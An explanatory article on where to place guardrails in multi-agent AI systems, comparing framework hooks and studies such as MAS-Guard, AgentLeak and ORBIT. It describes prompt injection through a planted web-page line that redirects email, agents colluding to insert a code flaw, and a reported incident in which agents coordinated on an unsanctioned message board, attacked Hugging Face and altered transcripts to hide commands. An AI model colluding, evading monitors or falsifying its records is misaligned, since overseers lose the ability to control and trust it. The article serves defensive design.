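# Where to place guardrails in conversations between AI agents

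## How a message between agents is both an output and an input

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output. In a chatbot, the input is a person's question and the output is the model's answer. An operator (the person or company that runs the service) who wants to keep out harmful text can check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the person. Each such check is called a *guardrail*. It may be a fixed rule, such as a search for credit card numbers, a classifier trained to recognise one kind of text, or a second language model with instructions about what to let through. A guardrail can allow the text, attach a warning, hold it for a person's approval or block it.

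An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop and can act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent as a system that observes an environment and takes actions in it, usually towards a goal. The language model makes the decisions, and ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, carries them out.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, defines a message as content with a role, which records where the text came from, and optionally a recipient. The messages the model receives at any moment make up its *context*. A message that the model addresses to a *tool*, a program such as a web browser or a code interpreter, is a *tool call*. The software runs the program, appends the result to the context as a new message and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the model marks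 its turn as finished. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which a person can read before acting on it, a bad tool call may send an email or delete a file before anyone sees it.

If a second agent replaces the tool, the two agents are in conversation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) formalizes this. Each agent has a language model, a set of tools and a memory. At every step, the system appends an agent's calls and reply to that agent's context, collects the responses, and runs the agents those responses concern. One agent's output thus becomes part of another agent's input, possibly without a person reading it first.

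Many such systems have an *orchestrator*, an agent that hands out tasks and combines the results. A message that assigns a task to another agent is a *delegation*, and the message that brings back the result is a *return*. One reason to delegate is to keep material out of the orchestrator's context. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that this is the real value of a subagent, since a researcher subagent can read forty web pages and return half a page.

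### One task in eight messages

Suppose a user wants a summary of the week's copper market emailed to a colleague, and mentions as background that the firm plans to sell its own copper in November. The orchestrator can call three agents: a researcher that reads the web, an analyst that runs code, and a mailer that sends email.

| Message | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | user | orchestrator | the request, the colleague's address, the remark about November |
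| m2 | orchestrator | researcher | delegation: find this week's prices and news |
| m3 | researcher | orchestrator | return: findings, with passages from web pages |
| m4 | orchestrator | analyst | delegation: calculate the price changes |
| m5 | analyst | orchestrator | return: the figures |
| m6 | orchestrator | mailer | delegation: send this summary to this address |
| m7 | mailer | orchestrator | return: confirmation |
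| m8 | orchestrator | user | report that the task is done |

The tool calls happen between these messages. The researcher fetches pages between m2 and m3, the analyst runs its code between m4 and m5, and the email goes out between m6 and m7. A chatbot's two checks would be applied to m1 and m8. Neither would cover the incoming web text, and the check on m8 would run after the colleague has the email.

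AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, lists messages between agents both as a way text enters an agent and as a way text leaves one. At the lowest of its five maturity levels, an operator checks direct user messages at most and trusts the rest.

A message's authority also changes when it passes from one agent to another. When the orchestrator writes m2, the message is model output, which has no authority by default in OpenAI's ranking of instructions. But the researcher receives m2 as its instructions. Under Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its subagents, and Claude gives weight to instructions from those roles. Under the same guidelines, whatever a subagent sends back counts as information, so the orchestrator can treat an instruction in m3 as a fact about m3 and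 has no obligation to follow it.

That is the intended behaviour, but no mechanism guarantees it. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine can keep commands and data apart because it processes them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can make a model less likely to obey a sentence it was only meant to read by training it to favour real instructions or by marking outside material as data, but neither method creates a firm boundary between instructions and data.

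### The sender's question and the receiver's question

An operator can check a message between agents as the sender's output, to decide whether the sender should have said it, or as the receiver's input, to decide whether the receiver can safely act on it with its tools and permissions. The same message can pass one check and fail the other.

Somebody has planted a line on one of the web pages that the researcher reports on in m3, stating that weekly summaries must also go to a certain archive address. The researcher's job was to report what the pages contain, and it accurately gives the findings, the prices, and a note that the page contains an instruction to send copies to that address. The report is sound, since it contains no private data or falsehoods and stays on the subject. But the orchestrator can have email sent, and if it adds the archive address to m6, a stranger receives the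 summary and perhaps the remark about November with it.

Security engineers call a component in the researcher's position a confused deputy, because it has authority that an outsider lacks and the outsider gets to use it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed the effect in three open-source frameworks. A subagent honestly reported what it had found in a file or on a web page, and its report made the outsider's request look like the output of a trusted agent. A malicious web page led the systems to run harmful code in 45 to 64% of attempts, averaged across models. Those models are now old and the figures are out of date, but the finding about how the attack worked is still relevant. It succeeded even where the individual agents resisted planted instructions, because it went through the status reports and error messages that an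 orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, make the same point about current systems, where a message between agents is both task data and a control signal.

The answer to the receiver's question depends on which agent receives the message. If the same m3 goes to an agent that can only write prose, the worst result is an odd sentence. David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the receiver's tools, and passes on a rule from two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would end the copper task at m3, because the author of a random web page has no right to send email from the user's account. An operator who wants web research and email in one task has to accept some of the risk and monitor for it.

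A message can also be safe as an input but unsafe as an output. If the orchestrator copies the remark about November into m2, the researcher can safely act on m2, but the orchestrator should not have shared the remark, especially with an agent that types search terms into outside websites. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a medical example in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete record to a verification agent when delegating to it.

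### What one check would have to see

Frameworks often handle the two questions separately. AG2, an open-source framework for building groups of agents, lets a developer register separate input and output guardrails on the same agent. One output guardrail in AG2's documentation is a text pattern that matches words like "password" and digits formatted like a card number. This check covers part of the sender's question and needs only the text.

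To answer both questions about m3, a check needs much more context. It needs the orchestrator's request in m2, the fact that the sentence about the archive came from a web page, and the fact that the orchestrator can send email through the mailer. It also needs m1, where the user named one recipient. Together, these show that the second address is a problem because it came from the web and not from the user.

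Kachuee and colleagues build their guardrail system on event records that contain roughly a type, a sender, a receiver, a payload and the observable context. The system's owner writes a charter for every agent, with one contract for what it may receive and another for what it may send. A central configuration lists which agents may talk to each other. In one of their test runs, a request expanded a quiz task for one student to include access to the individual records of all students. The guardrail inside the agent and the checks on routes and formats let the request through, but the check against the agent's charter blocked it.

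More context is not always better, though, because it can also contain the planted text. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that stands in for the user's approval in Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode is becoming the default on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The engineers deliberately show the classifier only user messages and tool calls, withholding the agent's own prose and all tool results, so neither the agent's justifications nor a hostile web page can influence its decision. The classifier did better this way on their test set of overreaching actions. The drawback is that it cannot trace where the agent got its information. If the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

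Such a classifier would probably catch the second address in the mailer's tool call if its input included m1, even without m3. But inside the mailer the "user message" is m6, which already contains both addresses, so the call looks fully authorised. Anthropic gives this as its reason for checking the delegation itself, when it is still possible to tell that an agent made the choice, not the user.

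### When a check runs, and how it fails

A *blocking check* must finish before the system delivers the message or carries out the action. A *passive check* reads a copy while the conversation goes on, and can only react afterwards. A passive check on m3 may still be in time if it finishes before the orchestrator writes m6, but a passive check on m6 will probably finish after the email has been sent. "Blocking" refers only to when the check runs, so a blocking check may be unable to stop a message. For example, when a subagent returns its work in Claude Code, the check runs before delivery but can only put a warning in front of the result.

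A check's *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of harmful items it lets through. Making a check stricter usually lowers its miss rate but raises its false alarm rate. Checking all eight messages gives an operator eight chances to catch a problem, but any of those checks could also interrupt a harmless task.

### What can go wrong in the messages

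Planted instructions have been studied the most, and they still work on some 2026 models, to varying degrees. Kachuee and colleagues measured an average attack success of 24.0% for GPT-5.6-Terra without guardrails, on a benchmark in which the attack travels from agent to agent. They also rebuilt a workflow close to the copper example, with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. There the same model exposed almost nothing (a score of 0.1%), while Grok-4.3 scored 16.3%, so an operator cannot judge the risk from the system's layout alone.

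Agents can leak private data to each other without an attacker. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models of the GPT-4o generation. Each scenario had a set of private fields and a list of those the task required. Messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs and final outputs in 27.2%. A single agent doing the same work leaked in 43.2% of its final outputs, so dividing the work reduced leaks in the final output but increased leaks overall. According to the paper's summary, checks on outputs alone miss 41.7% of violations. This seems to understate the result, because 41.7% is a share of all runs, the difference between the 68.9% that leaked anywhere and the 27.2% that leaked in the final output. Of the runs that leaked, about 60% had a clean final output. The definition of a leak is strict, however. A private field that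 reaches a second agent counts unless the task needs it there, even if one company owns both agents.

A message can also carry a plain error. The analyst reports a monthly price change as a weekly one in m5, the orchestrator writes it into the summary, and the colleague reads it in an email that looks finished. A detector for planted text or personal data would miss this error because the message contains neither. Anthropic's reasons for checking actions include honest mistakes, such as an agent taking a shared resource for a test copy. It is much less clear how often one agent's error survives into the next agent's work. Kachuee and colleagues note that a local failure can spread through delegation and shared context, but they measured attacks, not ordinary errors.

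An operator can check every message or only some. AWS wants every input to an agent checked, with a strictness that varies with the risk. Anthropic checks only some tool calls. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents go through it. Tool calls are fairly easy to sort this way because the type of call gives a good idea of the possible damage. Messages are harder to sort, since an m3 with a planted line has the same sender, receiver and purpose as an m3 without one. An operator limited to two checks in the copper task might well put them on m3, where web text reaches the orchestrator, and on m6, the last message before the email goes out. That would leave m2 unchecked, so the remark about November would still get out.

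## Where checks can be attached, and what default settings leave unchecked

An operator who has decided to check m3 and m6 can attach the checks to *hooks*, which agent frameworks provide. A hook is a fixed point in the agent's loop where the framework runs the developer's own function. That function can let the text through, change it or stop it. Seven points between the user's request and the final answer are useful for checks. They differ in how much of the task a check can read and in how much has already happened when it runs.

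### From the request to the final answer

A check on the user's input reads m1 before any agent has used a tool, so one check can stop the whole job. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the developer can make this check blocking, so that the main agent waits for it to finish, or run it alongside the main agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent is costly or risky, and running the check alongside when speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work. Either way, the check sees only the user's words, so it can't catch the planted line about the archive address, which is on a web page that no agent has opened yet.

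The next point is the model call, where a check can read the agent's whole context, including the request, the tool results and the messages from other agents. It can also change the model's response before the rest of the system receives it. LangChain, another agent framework, has a hook that wraps around the call. CopilotKit's *Guardrails & DLP*, a guide to using LangChain's hooks in web applications, warns that if the model streams its answer piece by piece, the user's browser has already shown the words by the time the check reads the complete response. An agent usually receives another agent's message whole, so this gap probably matters most for m8.

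A check on an outgoing message runs on what the sender wrote. On m2, this check could remove the remark about November before the researcher gets the message. A check on an incoming message runs at the receiver, and the developer can make it stricter for an agent that sends email than for one that only writes prose. Both checks may run on identical text, but one outgoing message can have several receivers. In MetaGPT, a framework for software projects, every agent in the workflow can see every role's messages, according to El Yagoubi and colleagues.

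A check at the tool call reads the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient's address, and can stop an email before it is sent. In LangChain, the check can return a refusal in place of the tool's result, so the model sees the refusal and can try something else. OpenAI's toolkit can also pause the run until a person approves the call. The application can store the paused run and resume it later, even when the tool belongs to an agent that another agent is using as a tool. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to treat a review that times out as a refusal.

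A check on a tool result runs after the tool has acted, so it cannot recall a sent email. It can keep a fetched web page from reaching the researcher's model, and it is the first check that could find the planted line. A check on the final answer can remove private data from m8, but not from the copy in the colleague's inbox.

### What the frameworks offer

OpenAI's toolkit covers user input, final output and tools. AG2 has two schemes. Its *Guardrails* page describes the first, which attaches a check to one agent's input or output. When the check finds something, it hands the conversation to another agent the developer has named, such as one that handles compliance. The *Safeguards* page describes the second, a single policy file for the whole system. Each rule names a source, a destination, a method (a text pattern or a language model) and a response. Both pages describe AG2 Classic, an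 older version now in maintenance mode.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can check every model call with its Bedrock Guardrails. That check does not inspect the data that agents pass to each other through tools, so AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* adds three checkpoints for Strands, Amazon's agent toolkit. Google's Agent Development Kit has hooks called *callbacks*. Kachuee and colleagues cite the kit as an example of a toolkit whose agents can have a guardrail inside their own loop.

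| Framework | Where a check can run | What the check can do | What goes unread unless the developer adds a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | user input, final output, individual function tools | stop the run, redact, pause for a person's approval | messages between agents, and tools without their own guardrail |
| AG2 Classic | each agent's input and output, named sender-receiver pairs, tools, model calls, user input | block, mask, warn, hand over to another agent | any agent or pair without a rule |
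| LangChain middleware | start of the run, before, around and after each model call, around each tool call | end the run, rewrite a response, refuse a tool call | model output and tool results, if the developer relies on the built-in check for personal data |
| AWS Strands | incoming data, before and after each tool call, and each model call through Bedrock | block a message, cancel a call, replace a result | tool arguments and results, if only the check on model calls is on |
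| Google Agent Development Kit | callbacks in the agent's loop | stop an event before it takes effect | events without a callback |

AG2's policy file fits messages between agents best, because each rule names both the sender and the receiver. However, messages between a pair without a rule go unchecked. In AG2's example, a hospital system uses a data analyst, a planner and an outreach agent to send appointment reminders. One rule masks phone numbers and social security numbers in messages from the analyst to the planner. Another blocks planted instructions that the text-message tool returns to the outreach agent. No rule covers what the other agents send to the outreach agent, which needs the phone numbers to send text messages but has no obvious use for the social security numbers. The copper task's four agents can form twelve sender-receiver pairs. The task uses six of them, so its developer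 would need at least six rules.

A hook can also cover less than its name suggests. LangChain's built-in check for personal data reads only input unless the developer turns on separate settings for model output and tool results. CopilotKit warns that tool results are a frequent source of leaks. LangChain checks can also fail silently. The developer must declare in advance that a check can end the run, and if they forget, the run continues even when the check flags the text.

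Before a tool call, AWS's published sample code submits each argument to the guardrail separately, and only if the argument is plain text. If the mailer's email tool takes its recipients as a list, the guardrail never checks the archive address. Even if the address is plain text, the guardrail never receives it together with the email body, and it never receives m1 to compare them with. A developer could fix the list problem in a few lines, but many will paste the code unchanged.

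OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer for risky actions. The Agents SDK does not include that reviewer, so developers who build on it have to add their own.

### The copper task under OpenAI's rules

Suppose the developer of the copper system attaches one good input guardrail and one good output guardrail to all four agents. According to OpenAI, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. The orchestrator fills both roles in the copper task.

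| Message | Guardrail that runs | What it could have found |
|---|---|---|
| m1, user to orchestrator | orchestrator's input guardrail | a forbidden request |
| m2, orchestrator to researcher | none | the remark about November |
| m3, researcher to orchestrator | none | the planted line |
| m4, orchestrator to analyst | none | data the analyst does not need |
| m5, analyst to orchestrator | none | a monthly change labelled as weekly |
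| m6, orchestrator to mailer | none | the archive address |
| m7, mailer to orchestrator | none | a confirmation with two recipients |
| m8, orchestrator to user | orchestrator's output guardrail | private data in the report |

No guardrail checks six of the eight messages, even though every agent has two guardrails attached. If a developer starts each subagent as a separate run, it becomes the first agent of that run, and its guardrails should then work. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. One tool guardrail on the researcher's web results and one on the mailer's email tool would cover the planted line and the archive address. The analyst's error would still reach the colleague, and the remark about November might too.

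### What a check on the final output misses

AgentLeak, the privacy benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, measures part of this. The researchers ran every scenario twice on each model, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After dropping 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 pairs to compare. A typical scenario contained 29 private fields, of which the task needed three, and two domain experts had to agree on which ones it needed. A channel counted as leaking if it contained even one field the task didn't need.

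To find leaks, the researchers searched first for planted marker strings, then for patterns such as card numbers, and finally for paraphrases, using a small language model. On test segments, this detector flagged about 5% of the clean ones and missed about 7% of the leaking ones. The researchers call their leak rates lower bounds because the detector misses some leaks. But false alarms raise the measured rates, and a run with several segments has several chances of a false alarm.

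Messages between agents leaked more often than final outputs did for all five models. The last column below follows from the other figures in the paper.

| Model | Runs with a leak in a message | Runs with a leak in the final output | Leaking runs with a clean final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 3.3% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 17.2% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | 26.9% | 61% |
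| Mistral Large | 96.2% | 47.5% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.3% | 41.2% | 45% |

GPT-4o leaked much less often than GPT-4o mini in final outputs, but about equally often in messages between agents. Checking only final outputs would miss the largest share of leaks in the models whose final outputs were cleanest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least by a wide margin, but a check on its final output would have missed almost nine in ten of the runs that did leak.

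Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked. Leaks occurred in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attack, so most of the leaking was ordinary oversharing. In a smaller test of four frameworks without attacks, only 28 to 35% of runs leaked in messages, and the researchers attribute the lower rate to the absence of attacks. But the attack-free runs in the larger test leaked about twice as often, so something else in the setup must account for the difference. An operator should not use these figures to predict a particular leak rate.

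The models are also old. Kachuee and colleagues reran the scenarios with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and still found leaks in 23.1% of the attacked cases when no guardrail was present. They counted leaks across a different set of channels, so the two results are not comparable.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested defences on scenarios chosen to provoke disclosure, where final outputs leaked more often than internal channels, the reverse of the main result. A filter on the final output cut its leak rate from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%, because the filter never received the internal messages. Instructing the agents to protect privacy cut the final-output rate to 19% but the internal rate only to 29%.

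They then built a prototype that applied the same kind of redaction to messages and memory. Over 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks required the agents to share the data. This is good evidence that the position of the check mattered, but weaker evidence that an operator could get the same result, because the prototype worked from the benchmark's list of private fields and few companies have such a complete list for every task. Simple text patterns would not make up for a missing list. The marker and pattern searches together found only 18% of the leaks in the detector's test, because the models mostly paraphrased the data.

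### Agents that belong to someone else

All seven attachment points assume that the operator can run code inside the agent's loop. Kachuee and colleagues call an agent *opaque* when its owner exposes only requests and responses. Their example is another company's agent, which the operator can reach only through Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents.

If a vendor's agent replaces the researcher in the copper task, the operator can still check m2 and m3 but can't see the search terms or web pages. When m3 mentions an archive address, the operator must rely on the vendor's account of where it came from. Replacing the mailer with a vendor's agent is riskier. The operator can no longer put a check on the email tool, so m6 becomes the last thing anyone can stop, and a false confirmation in m7 would look the same as a true one. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that checks at the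 boundary may miss planted instructions, corrupted memory and hidden tool use inside such an agent. These checks also can't undo what the agent has already done.

An outside agent also makes oversharing more serious. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish oversharing, which is giving an agent more than its task needs, from a breach, in which the data reach an unauthorised party. Their benchmark mainly measures oversharing. The remark about November in m2 is oversharing if the researcher belongs to the same firm, but if the researcher belongs to a vendor, it reveals the planned sale to another company.

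### Files, memory and logs

Agents can also communicate without sending messages, when one writes a file or memory entry that another reads later. In AgentLeak, private fields appeared in shared memory in 46.7% of runs. All of those runs also leaked in a message or the final output, so checks on messages and final outputs would have flagged them anyway. That may not hold in larger systems, where agents can read memory left over from tasks they took no part in.

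If agents read and write files through tools, the hooks on tool calls and tool results cover both operations. If the framework manages the memory itself, the operator needs a check on each write. El Yagoubi and colleagues found no way to check memory writes or intercept messages in the four frameworks they tested. That finding is out of date, at least for messages, because they tested an early version of LangChain without the middleware hooks described above.

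Logs are also a shared store. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent private data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of cases, and the data appeared in the logs even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data reached tools in 74% of cases and logs in 85%, because the model sometimes mentioned a private fact in its reasoning but left it out of the tool call. An operator who records every message to check it later therefore creates a second copy of the private data and has to control who can read it.

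### Messages that are not text

Some agents communicate without text. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, calculates with them, and converts the result back into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on agents that pass the numbers directly to one another. The sender may pass on *embeddings*, which represent the words going into the model; *hidden states*, which are the output of one of its layers; or its *key-value cache*, the stored results that let a model continue from a text without processing it again.

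The main attraction is speed, since the sender does not have to write the message out and the receiver does not have to read it in. Liu gives the condition under which the transfer saves time:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

Here S is the size of the data and B is the speed of the connection. The other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, fit the sender's numbers to the receiver's model, and insert them. Ordinary messages can be faster when texts are short or the network is slow.

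A guardrail that reads text cannot read the numbers that agents pass to each other directly. Liu cites Brito and Baquero (2026), who found that checking only the text can miss a tampered cache. A cryptographic check can reject data that changed in transit, but it does not help if the sender itself passes on something harmful. Where an operator needs an audit trail, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the numbers and binding the two together. Binding them does not ensure that they mean the same thing, which Liu says future benchmarks should test.

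For now, an operator can avoid the problem by not using these methods. The methods require access to both models' internals, and most assume that both agents run the same model, so they mainly concern operators who host open models themselves. Even in such a system, the mailer would have to give its email tool a readable address, so a check on that tool call would still work.

### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

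Operators do not always know which channels their agents have. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant each agent to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 of the agents had written to each other on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

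The message board was inside a shared store of software packages that the agents used to install programs, so a framework would have handled the messages as tool calls and tool results. A check on tool calls could have read the text, but it would have had to recognise that an odd request to a package store was a message to another agent.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning from one agent's run. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, started work at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July, three weeks after the first message on the board and sixteen days after the end of the period they were investigating. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation.

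The record was missing a small part of the communication, and the agents had also used other, less important boards. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the record by making a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another. METR found only small alterations of this kind, but a passive check that reads transcripts would have assessed the wrong command, which is a reason to put the check where the tool runs.

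Reading everything afterwards was also expensive. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits to run the models. Noticing the attack while it was happening would have taken far less work. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were related to the attack. Anyone who knew about the board and opened five items at random that afternoon would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one related to it.

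## Checking every message

An operator who cannot predict which messages will matter can check all of them, but still has to decide whether to hold each message until its check is done. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares three arrangements. In each, a separate component called a sentinel inspects the messages, and a coordinator decides what to do about the findings.

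| Arrangement | What it can prevent before the receiver acts | What it can do once the receiver has acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-validation: every message waits for approval | delivery of any message the check flags | nothing, if the check let the message through | on every message |
| Passive listening: a reader gets a copy of every message | nothing, unless the reader finishes first | raise an alert, cut off an agent, stop later steps | almost none |
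| Hybrid: a blocking layer for critical threats, a passive reader for the rest | delivery of messages the blocking layer flags | raise an alert about what got through | moderate |

If a passive reader finds the planted line in m3 only after the orchestrator has started on m6, the coordinator can still stop the email until the mailer sends it. Once it is sent, the coordinator can only keep the same thing from happening next week.

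Cutting off the researcher would also leave m3 in the orchestrator's context. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) studies how toxic content keeps influencing a discussion between agents through the transcript and summaries in memory. If planted instructions persist the same way, the operator also has to clean the receiver's context.

Gosmar and Dahl tested a passive sentinel on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, flagged 419 of the 500 attacks and 57 of the 500 harmless messages. It caught all the easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. It did worst on false or unsupported statements, catching 68 of 100. It took about nine and a half seconds per message on a laptop, which is too long to hold up a live conversation.

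A false alarm rate of 11% is high for a check on every message. If false alarms were independent, about 62% of harmless runs of the copper task, which has eight messages, would set off at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately made the harmless messages difficult, for example by having some of them quote attacks.

### A monitor without memory

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a blocking check inside running multi-agent systems. The monitor is a small model, GPT-5 Nano, that receives one message or tool call at a time, with the name of the agent that produced it and a list of warning signs. It has no access to the rest of the conversation or to its own earlier judgements. It returns a score from 0 (clearly harmless) to 1 (clearly malicious), and the system blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold, normally 0.5. The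 system removes blocked messages from the conversation. It does not run blocked tool calls, and it tells the agent that they were blocked.

The most informative test used SWE-Bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. Several GPT-5.4 agents fixed different bugs in one shared copy of the code. In one version, one compromised agent also had hidden instructions to insert a security flaw. In another, two agents colluded, each adding a part of the flaw that was harmless on its own. Each condition had 50 cases.

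The researchers compared the monitor with three other defences. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions. The second, a "guardian", used the same small model as the monitor but also received everything the agent had written so far. The third, called dual-LLM, used a second model without tools to summarise whatever the tools returned, so the working agent never read the original text.

| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, colluding agents | Bugs fixed with no attack |
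|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Warning in the instructions | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor without memory | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian with history | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor cut the compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points, but none of the differences in the collusion column, including the monitor's, is statistically reliable. Only dual-LLM detectably reduced performance on harmless work, by about nine points, because its summaries lost information that the agents needed. The monitor's drop of 3.5 points could be due to chance, although with so few tasks the true drop could be as large as nine points.

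At the 0.5 threshold, the monitor made 27 false blocks across 14 of the 50 harmless tasks. These did little damage because the agents usually recovered by trying another approach, which coding agents can do easily. A false block on m6 in the copper task might only delay the email, but an agent handling a payment deadline may not be able to retry in time.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced the false blocks to 10 and let the compromised agent succeed in 20% of cases. At 0.9, there were 3 false blocks and the agent succeeded in 30% of cases. An operator cannot simply copy a good threshold from one model to another. Gosmar and Dahl first ran a second model, Qwen3 8B, at the same thresholds as Gemma. When they chose new thresholds on half of their messages and tested them on the other half, the share of attacks Qwen3 caught rose from 40% to 69%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6%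 to 4.1%. Much of the apparent difference between the two models came from where their scores fell on the scale.

Checking every action had no clear advantage against plainly harmful requests from a user. In a web-browsing test with Qwen3-235B, a model that often complied with such requests, each of the four defences cut attack success from 36% to between 7% and 10%. The warning in the instructions did as well as the monitor and needs no extra model calls. The warning works by making an agent more likely to refuse, so it has little effect on an agent whose own instructions contain the attack.

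Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were fixed texts that did not adapt to the defences, which probably makes the defences look better than they are. They also excluded the results of a task-allocation test with newer models, because the monitor was so slow that the agents completed only about 40% of their turns before time ran out.

### MAS-Guard's three layers

ORBIT's monitor has no information about an agent's job or whom the agent should talk to. MAS-Guard, the system by Kachuee and colleagues with a written charter for each agent, uses both. It covers events between an agent and users, tools or other agents, and it has three layers.

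The local layer runs three checks inside an agent's loop. Gemma-4-26B, a model separate from the agents, checks for planted instructions in the user's input, for planted instructions in a tool's result, and for tool calls that do not serve the user's task. It lets unclear cases pass.

The code rules reject a message between agents if it takes a forbidden route, has the wrong format or uses a capability outside the agent's role. The charter checks then use a model to compare the message's content with the charters of the sender and the receiver.

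A violation leads to one of three responses, depending on the configuration. *Reflect* returns feedback to the agent so that it can correct itself, *confirm* pauses for the user's approval, and *block* stops the event. If no check finds a violation, the response is *allow*. When checks produce different responses, the strictest one applies.

With a strictest-wins rule, a false alarm from any check can hold up the work, so adding a check can make a system worse. Gosmar and Dahl added four simple text patterns to Gemma 4, so that either the patterns or the model could flag a message. The patterns caught no attack that the model had missed, and they raised the false alarm rate from 11% to 17%.

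MAS-Guard's coverage also has gaps. The local check on tool calls skips any tool the developer has marked as read-only. If the copper system's developer marks the web search that way, the check will not run on a search that mentions the planned sale in November. For other tools, the check tests whether the kind of action fits the task but does not verify the arguments. The user did ask for an email, so a call to the email tool looks appropriate even with the archive address in it. The mailer's charter is meant to catch that address, and one of the paper's example charters forbids notifications to anyone the authorised task does not name.

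### What the layers contribute

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three agent models. The overall attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. None of the eight other defences they tried had a lower overall rate with any of the models.

However, more than half of the attack cases come from two single-agent benchmarks. On the four multi-agent benchmarks alone, the cuts are about 64%, 80% and 64%, calculated from the paper's figures. These figures are more relevant to an operator worried about conversations between agents.

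The researchers also switched the layers on and off with GPT-5.6-Terra. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Layers switched on | ACIArena: attacks that spread between agents | AgentLeak: private data | TAMAS: deceptive or compromised agents | ASB: malicious tool use, one agent | OverThink: wasted reasoning, one agent | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
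| Code rules | 22.3 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 44.7 | 33.4 | 26.4 |
| Local checks | 23.8 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Charter checks | 12.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 21.7 |
| Local and charter checks | 12.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| All three | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The sixth benchmark, a workflow with a database agent and a notification agent, stayed at or below 0.2% throughout.

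The local checks account for most of the overall improvement, but they barely reduced attacks that spread between agents, which the charter checks halved. In one AgentLeak case, an assistant sent a reviewer an otherwise ordinary draft letter with an invented social security number and a request to remember it. The message went through and the number leaked when only the local checks were on, but with all three layers on, the charter checks blocked the disclosure and the agents still completed the task.

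The code rules made little difference because most of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. The rules are still worth having because they take almost no compute to run and give the same result for the same message every time.

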